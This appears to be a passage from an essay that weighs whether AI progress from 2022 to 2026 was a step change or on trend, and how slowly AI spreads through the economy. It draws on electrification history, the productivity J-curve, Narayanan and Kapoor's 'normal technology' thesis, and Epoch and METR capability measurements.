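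The first reader defended the incremental view by arguing that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue, so that jump reveals little, and that what matters is whether income then climbs steadily. There was also evidence that the lines weren't arbitrary, since Google researchers had scored chatbots on how sensible and specific their replies were and found that the scores rose in nearly a straight line as prediction error fell. The reader admitted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might behave differently.

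Go shows how progress can be both incremental and transformative. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. A program rated 400 points below a champion wins about 9% of their games. If its rating rises by a steady 200 points a year, its share of wins rises to 24% after one year, then to 50%, 76% and 91% over the next three. Steady improvement thus takes the program from nearly always losing to nearly always winning in four years. Someone who knew the champion's rating could have forecast when the program would overtake the champion, but for most jobs nobody knows the equivalent of that rating.

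ChatGPT's user numbers rose sharply while its underlying abilities hardly changed. Whether that counts as smooth change depends on whether one measures users or abilities.

### Why "on trend" doesn't mean "small"

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals can follow its trend exactly and still change enormously. If a piece of software saved an office one hour of work in its first year, and twice as much each year after that, it would save about 2,000 hours in its twelfth year, roughly the hours of a full-time job.

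| Years after launch | Hours saved that year | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | One hour |
| 5 | 32 | Less than a working week |
| 8 | 256 | Six weeks |
| 10 | 1,024 | Half a job |
| 11 | 2,048 | One job |
| 14 | 16,384 | Eight jobs |

The growth rate is constant, yet the manager could fairly call the software a toy for the first five years, and six years later it does a whole person's work. Each year's increase is larger than all the earlier increases combined, so the latest year always feels like the turning point.

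By the same arithmetic, if the software saved 64 hours in year five instead of 32, it would be twice as useful as expected but only one year ahead of its trend. That would be a step change, or discontinuity, of one year. On a slow trend, one year of progress might be barely noticeable.

Christiano made the same point about the whole economy when he defined a slow takeoff. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. When he and Yudkowsky argued, the world economy was growing by 3% to 4% a year, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

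## The case that AI is transformative but spreads slowly

Even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles over a four-year period. Other people expect no such growth for decades, although they think AI could eventually matter as much as electricity did. They accept that AI systems may improve in leaps, but think firms, professions and governments will take much longer to reorganise around them. Most of their evidence comes from the history of earlier technologies.

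### Solow's remark about computers

In *We'd Better Watch Out*, a July 1987 piece in the New York Times Book Review, the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who believed that programmable automation had revolutionised factories but wrote that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He pointed out that productivity growth had slowed, even in Japan, although people everywhere felt that they were living through a technological revolution.

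The economic historian Paul David (2000) wrote in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that this became a leading puzzle in economics almost overnight. In his figures, US total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. At the earlier rate, it would have risen by 39% over those 23 years instead of less than 1%.

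Some economists thought the statistics missed the gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David believed the gains were real but would take much longer to arrive than people expected. A new general-purpose technology needs new buildings, skills, laws and habits, and he wrote that putting these in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". He accused enthusiasts of "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of older people, because they could picture the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. He added that when the gains did not appear on time, other observers tended to dismiss the technology.

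### Electric motors and the rebuilt factory

Ten years earlier, David (1990) had observed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that someone in 1900 could have said of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, what Solow said of computers. Edison's first central power station had opened nearly twenty years before, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

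In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to put the machines where the shafts ran, stack the floors to keep the shafts short, and build walls strong enough to hold everything up. When they bought electric motors, they usually adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned one section of shaft for a group of machines. They kept the same building and order of work because scrapping a factory that still worked would have cost more than it saved. Many also kept their old engines, so they had more capital without much more output.

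The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that because power arrived by wire, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in a lighter and cheaper building. Materials no longer travelled back and forth, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Devine (1983) showed in *From Shafts to Wires* that the extra output from the same workers and equipment mattered more than the energy saved.

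Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity's share of factory power rose to nearly 80% over that decade, but it was already just over 50% at the start, which suggests that adoption can be high before most of the benefit arrives.

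The productivity surge of the 1920s had causes besides electricity. Power became much cheaper after about 1914. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as the new factories allowed it. David and Wright attribute the surge to this coincidence. On that account, the roughly forty years between Edison's power station and the surge are not a fixed delay that AI must repeat.

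### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, add that such a transition also distorts the statistics. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its work and train its staff. The resulting know-how is an investment, much like a new building, but national accounts measure it poorly. This has opposite effects at different times:

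- **While the firm builds the know-how**, statisticians count the hours as an input but not the know-how as an output. Productivity looks lower than it is.
- **Once the firm uses the know-how**, statisticians count the extra products but not the know-how that helped to make them. Productivity looks higher than it is.

On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

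Suppose a firm's employees work 10,000 hours a year at $50 an hour and make products worth $500,000. Ignoring machinery and materials, its output equals its input, so its productivity is 1.00. It then adopts AI and spends 2,000 hours on redesign and training in the first year and 1,000 in the second. The example below values the resulting know-how at what it cost and counts 20% of that cost as an input in each later year.

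| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent making products | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Products made per such hour | $50 | $50 | $55 | $60 |
| Value of products | $500,000 | $400,000 | $495,000 | $600,000 |
| Know-how built | $0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Wages | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Use of earlier know-how | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
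| **Measured productivity** (products ÷ wages) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| **True productivity** (products and know-how ÷ wages and use of know-how) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.13 |

In year 1 the official figure shows a 20% fall in productivity, though the firm is as productive as before. In years 2 and 3 it shows growth of 24% and 21%, when true growth is 5% and 8%. By year 3 the official level of productivity is too high, because it includes the return on three thousand hours of past work but doesn't count those hours as an input.

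Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if the measure had included the know-how behind computer hardware and software. That gap accumulated over many years of investment, so it is not an annual growth rate.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse too much. The true figures in the table depend on the know-how being worth what it cost. If the redesign had failed, the firm would have wasted the hours, and the official 0.80 would have been right. David acknowledged that firms can spend years exploring blind alleys. A dip in productivity is expected from both valuable and useless investments, and only the later rise can tell them apart.

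### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they also consider transformative. They contrast this with the idea of AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent and escape human control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if AI research speeds up without limit.

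They argue that a discovery must pass through several stages before it affects the economy. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and what slows it down.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | "Uplift" studies of whether a product helps people work | Making a capable system reliable |
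| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

Surveys that count only users can overstate how widely a technology has been adopted. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about a quarter more productive while using it.

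#### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old, and none used a transformer.

One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways that their developers' tests don't reveal. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" cases that a doctor had already noticed.

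Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed the best human chess players within hours by playing against itself, which it could do freely because a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but a driving error can kill someone, so developers had to expand testing gradually over more than two decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. They think this gap has also held back AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking travel. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time. An agent that impresses in a demonstration may therefore still be too unreliable for a business to leave unsupervised.

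#### Why a high score can mean little

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that GPT-4's bar exam result is very little evidence of whether the model can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised rules, which language models do well. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to test because it has clear right answers, but automating it would not change the profession much. Automating the preparation of court filings would have a far larger effect, but that work is hard to test because it requires judgment about strategy, on which good lawyers disagree.

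This is a strong objection to inferring economic effects from exam scores, but it is weaker against newer tests that use long, realistic tasks. In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on "long, messy tasks", according to *At a glance*, a list of their main essays.

### What they clarified later

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor complained, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that many people had come round to their view for the wrong reason. Interest in their original essay had jumped after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users that summer. But they had never argued that AI would stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough tests their position. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come when people put it to use.

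They also distinguished diffusion from deployment, which only means making a product available. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

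Much of their 2026 work applied these ideas to particular jobs. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that in February they and a colleague proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Another essay that month argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. The September guide gives one reason, which is that law is so competitive that faster work may just lead to more work. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft motions in half the time, each may file twice as many, leaving their clients' bills unchanged.

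In May, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argued for independent evaluation, citing Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an essay that AI hadn't replaced software engineers and wouldn't.

### Software needs no new factories

One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that a company can give every employee a chatbot immediately, whereas a factory owner had to put up a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, saying that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster and has made it feel much faster. People who bought a home internet connection in the 1990s had often spent years getting used to the idea while prices fell. Now people have to decide whether to use each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it.

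Reorganising factory work around electric motors was harder and slower than installing them. David thought that reorganising work around computers might be harder still. Factory buildings eventually wear out, which gives the owner an occasion to redesign them, but a firm's records and procedures don't. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so a developer can't just feed it to a model. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

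That answer works best for established organisations. The best electric factories appeared first in fast-growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, where firms were building new plants anyway. A start-up has no old procedures to replace and can organise itself around AI from its first day. If start-ups take business from older firms, an industry could change faster than any of its established companies.

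### Whether AI can speed up its own spread

A motor couldn't redesign a factory or train the workers, but AI can help with both. For example, it can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and answer employees' questions about how to use it. The blogger theahura (2026) goes further in *AI is not a normal technology*, arguing that the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything people can. Developers could pay to record people doing any task and add the recordings to the training data. If that works for every task, including managing other AI systems, then almost by definition no jobs will be left. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, puts more weight on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

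Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. A drug still needs trials on patients, a hospital still has to follow the law, and companies may refuse to share their data. They also expect that when a task becomes cheap to automate, people will move to other work, especially specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Narayanan gives the example of radiologists, whose numbers are projected to grow for decades although nobody seems to have identified anything they do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The example counts against theahura's argument, though radiology is heavily regulated and may not be typical.

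They acknowledge that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In August 2026 they reported that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, but they called this early evidence from two case studies.

The Riemann hypothesis was settled three months later, in a field where a computer can check a proof and nobody has to approve it or reorganise around it. AI research is partly like that, because many of its experiments run entirely on computers. Methods could therefore improve extremely quickly while hospitals and courts changed at their usual speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for this, but such a gap would greatly increase the pressure on the later stages, and it has no precedent in the history of electricity.

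### The argument over the word "normal"

In a 2026 interview, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still "feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to wishful thinking, and argues that better governance and alignment research are urgent because superintelligent AI could bring such large changes. Watters objects to the word "normal" from the perspective of education in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). Even a largely admiring review on the law site Jotwell predicted that people would misread the label, though it thought the misreading might be constructive.

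Narayanan told Mounk that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" and that people should take the technology seriously. In the 2025 guide, the two say that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have signalled their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional. They also call their core claim very weak, even "almost tautological": AI affects society when people use it, and many things can delay that. Few people would dispute this, but the timing is contentious.

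The timing is hard to test if we take the comparison with electricity literally. December 2026 is four years after ChatGPT's release, which corresponds to the mid-1880s, four years after Edison's power station opened. On that schedule, weak productivity figures would prove nothing now or in 2040. But Narayanan and Kapoor have also made some nearer predictions. They expect AI to keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025, which mathematicians already have good grounds to dispute.

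## Whether AI capability rose above its earlier trend

How suddenly AI improved makes little difference to the view that it spreads slowly, but a great deal to the other two. Checking whether the systems of 2022 and 2023 rose above the earlier trend requires a record of earlier scores and a rule for measuring the gap.

### The size of a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collected cases of sudden technological progress to find out how common they are. It measures a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived:

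discontinuity = (new level − last level) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last level

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the development came 95 years early.

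The group calls a jump moderate if it equals more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals more than 100. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, yet 18 of the 38 had none of more than 10 years.

Choosing the past rate takes the most judgment. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher picks the stretch of history that seems to form the current trend, decides whether it is linear or exponential, and calculates the average rate of progress from its first point to its last. After one sudden jump, the researcher keeps the old rate and adopts a faster one only if a second jump follows. A jump counts as "robust" only if the earlier points formed a clear trend and the new one clearly departs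 from it.

AlexNet, a neural network that entered the ImageNet picture-labelling contest in 2012, is one of the group's AI cases. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the earlier trend when progress is measured by the error rate, four years by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years by 1 divided by the error rate. The last two measures give more credit for gains at low error rates, since cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. Two years of earlier results were too few to show which measure fitted best.

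Computer chess improved more steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the Elo rating of the best program on a Swedish ranking list from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The only notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years, and the list had moved some programs to faster computers at about that time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, during this steady climb. The list covers programs on standard hardware, so it can't show whether Deep Blue, a purpose-built machine, was ahead of the trend.

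A ten-year threshold suits technologies that improve slowly, such as bridges. To meet it in March 2023, GPT-4 would have had to reach the level expected for 2033 on the earlier trend. In AI, most users would notice a jump of even one or two years.

### One score from many benchmarks

Benchmarks stop being useful for long-term comparisons once models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that before GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, models already had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests where GPT-3 had scored respectably. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had reached 93% on MMLU.

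Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a companion index of mathematics. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

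σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model two units above has an 88% chance. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable scores if other models took both tests, which shows how much harder one test is than the other. The main index works the same way, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

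Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours or amount of money, so the complaint about "straight lines in the wrong variables" applies to this index too. The index can also rise smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly.

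### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

Epoch AI's public index starts in 2023, but Epoch extended it back to December 2021 for a study of longer trends. On the extended index, GPT-3.5, which Epoch dates to 15 March 2022, scored 118.62. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored 125.80. The best score rose by 7.18 points in a year. GPT-4 was ahead of the earlier trend if a gain of that size would normally have taken longer.

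| Assumed past rate (points a year) | Origin of the rate | Years of progress in 7.18 points | GPT-4's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Gopher (December 2021) to GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 10 months late |
| 15.5 | Epoch's trend after April 2024 | 0.46 | 6 months late |
| 8.3 | Epoch's trend from December 2021 to April 2024 | 0.86 | 7 weeks late |
| 4 | Hypothetical | 1.8 | 10 months early |
| 2 | Hypothetical | 3.6 | 2 years 7 months early |

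Applied strictly, the AI Impacts method uses only data from before GPT-4, which gives a rate of 55 points a year. That rate deserves little weight because it rests on 97 days in which several companies happened to publish large models. The rate of 8.3 points a year is more believable, but Epoch fitted it to a period that includes GPT-4 and the year after, so using it assumes part of what we want to test. For GPT-4 to have come ten years early, the earlier rate would need to have been about 0.65 points a year, and nothing in the data suggests progress that slow.

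The scores are also uncertain, especially for models from before 2023, which were tested on few of the benchmarks in the index. Epoch's interval is 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 belongs at the bottom of its interval and GPT-4 at the top, the gain was 28 points, and GPT-4 came 2.4 years earlier than a rate of 8.3 points a year would predict. That is the most favourable reading for a step change, but it is unlikely.

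If there was a jump on this index, GPT-3.5 may be a better candidate for it. The previous record was 109.97, set in January 2022 by Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. GPT-3.5 beat it by almost 9 points less than seven weeks later. At 8.3 points a year, that puts GPT-3.5 about eleven months early. But the interval for Megatron-Turing's score runs from 94 to 127, so the true gap is very uncertain.

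Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, which came out more than eight months after the date in Epoch's table. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the 7.18-point gain took 104 days, and GPT-4 arrived seven months earlier than it would have at the same rate. That may be part of why GPT-4 seemed so sudden. The public got about a year's progress in fifteen weeks because OpenAI had been slow to offer them the earlier model.

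#### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 then held the record for almost a year. In data Epoch AI collected in September 2026, the first model to pass it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, on 29 February 2024, by 0.3 points. The best 2023 model that Epoch scored from a company other than OpenAI was Anthropic's Claude Instant, five points behind GPT-4.

If the whole field had made a step change, several companies' models should have improved sharply at about the same time. GPT-4's lead suggests instead that one company had moved ahead and the others needed a year to catch up. Epoch's straight line through the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, also supports this. The line rises 6 points a year and starts 3 points below GPT-4, so GPT-4 was about half a year ahead of the pace that followed.

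### The length of task an AI system can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a system's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. This is the length of task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To measure an AI system's time horizon, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a computer can mark. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each AI system tries every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system that succeeds on 73% of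 half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 27% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and that AI agents usually finish much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each problem, so an employee who knows the project would be quicker.

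In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its estimates, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. It didn't rerun the oldest models.

| Model | Released | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not rerun |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | not rerun |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
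| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

On the original estimates, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Epoch judged both gains consistent with the long-run trend, and a rough calculation for GPT-4 supports this. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every 196 days. At that rate, a 36-fold gain, or 5.2 doublings, should take 1,013 days, and GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3.

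Measured from GPT-3.5 instead, GPT-4 looks about eight months early. Its horizon was nine times as long, which is 3.2 doublings, or about 620 days of progress, in a single year. The two results are consistent because GPT-3.5 was about nine months behind the trend from GPT-3, and GPT-4 caught up. One weakness of this comparison is that the GPT-3.5 version METR tested dates from September 2023 and may differ from the 2022 model.

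With the revised figures, GPT-5's time horizon is now 61 times GPT-4's, which makes the later generation's gain much larger than the earlier one's. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it chooses.

Two later analyses from outside METR tested the measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time, but the blogger lacked the data to check.

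Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that extra human time adds very little difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and the leading models had passed the top of it by the end of 2024. METR's chart therefore overstates progress in the two years after GPT-4 and understates later progress.

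### The speed-up of 2024

The rate of progress on the Epoch index nearly doubled about a year after GPT-4. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend between the lines at 8 April 2024, with the record rising by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The date of the bend is uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also didn't compare this fit with a smooth exponential curve, which would get steeper over time too.

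Epoch's April 2026 study was a stricter test. Adding bends to a curve will nearly always make it fit past data better, so the researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. They compared eight:

- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that steepen in different ways, from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity on a finite date

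In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning (or "thinking") models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train such models heavily with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They measured the error mainly over the following six months, using the square root of the average squared error. If a curve predicts 140 and 144 and the models score 143 and 148, the errors are 3 and 4 and the result is about 3.5. They also prepared the data in four ways, so that more frequent model releases wouldn't by themselves look like faster progress.

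The study compared how well different curves predicted four measures of AI capability: the Epoch index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress had clearly sped up on the first three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other steepening curves did nearly as well, so the study can't establish the current growth rate or whether it will keep rising.

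WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. A model gets only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. Only about twelve months of WeirdML scores predate reasoning models, which also makes a speed-up hard to detect. The measures that did speed up mostly test programming and mathematics. Epoch warns that AI may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose results are harder to check.

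By September 2026 Epoch had more data and similar results. Record scores set by reasoning models were rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model.

By the AI Impacts method, o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, came about two years ahead of the earlier trend. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record on the September 2026 version of the index rose by only 3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. At 3 points a year, that is 2.2 years of progress, or about two years after subtracting the twelve weeks. Even at 6 points a year, o1-mini came ten months early. No past rate based on actual data gives GPT-4 a jump that large, yet o1-mini's release caused far less public excitement than GPT-4's.

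### What this means for 2022 and 2023

AI capability now seems to have grown more slowly during the period that people remember as the breakthrough. METR's original estimates show the same pattern as the index, with the horizon doubling every 198 days from GPT-3 to GPT-4, every 258 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 132 days from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the revised tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for the version released that March.

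On capability, the incremental view is better supported for those two years, in that GPT-4 was within about a year of where the earlier trend would have put it. A step change is still possible, because the earlier rate of progress is poorly known and an index of average ability may miss the point at which a model becomes good enough to be worth using. The jump may also have come later than proponents of a step change thought, in September 2024.

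This evidence is less favorable to the critics who expected the technology to stall. GPT-4 held the record for so long that progress seemed to have plateaued by early 2024. A forecast extrapolated from that period would have put the record at about 127 by June 2026, but it was actually 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is about five times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

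### The record to late 2026

METR has had trouble keeping its tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measurements below that level are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others would take.

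On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential on some abilities but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

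Progress in Anthropic's own models may have sped up a second time. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the change to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of any later speed-up is a return to normal.

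Outsiders can't fully check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch's public data also don't clearly show the second speed-up and still fit a straight line up to June 2026, but METR had included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

AI agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing certain kinds of code. By that measure, the 50% horizon inside OpenAI was under four hours in October, although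 METR's chart had passed 16 hours by May.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes this as proof that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do, and argues that the gap is widening. He is right that the forecasts overstate it. His claim that the gap is widening is less certain, because it concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and the OpenAI figures above suggest quick progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could manage at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months.

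The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

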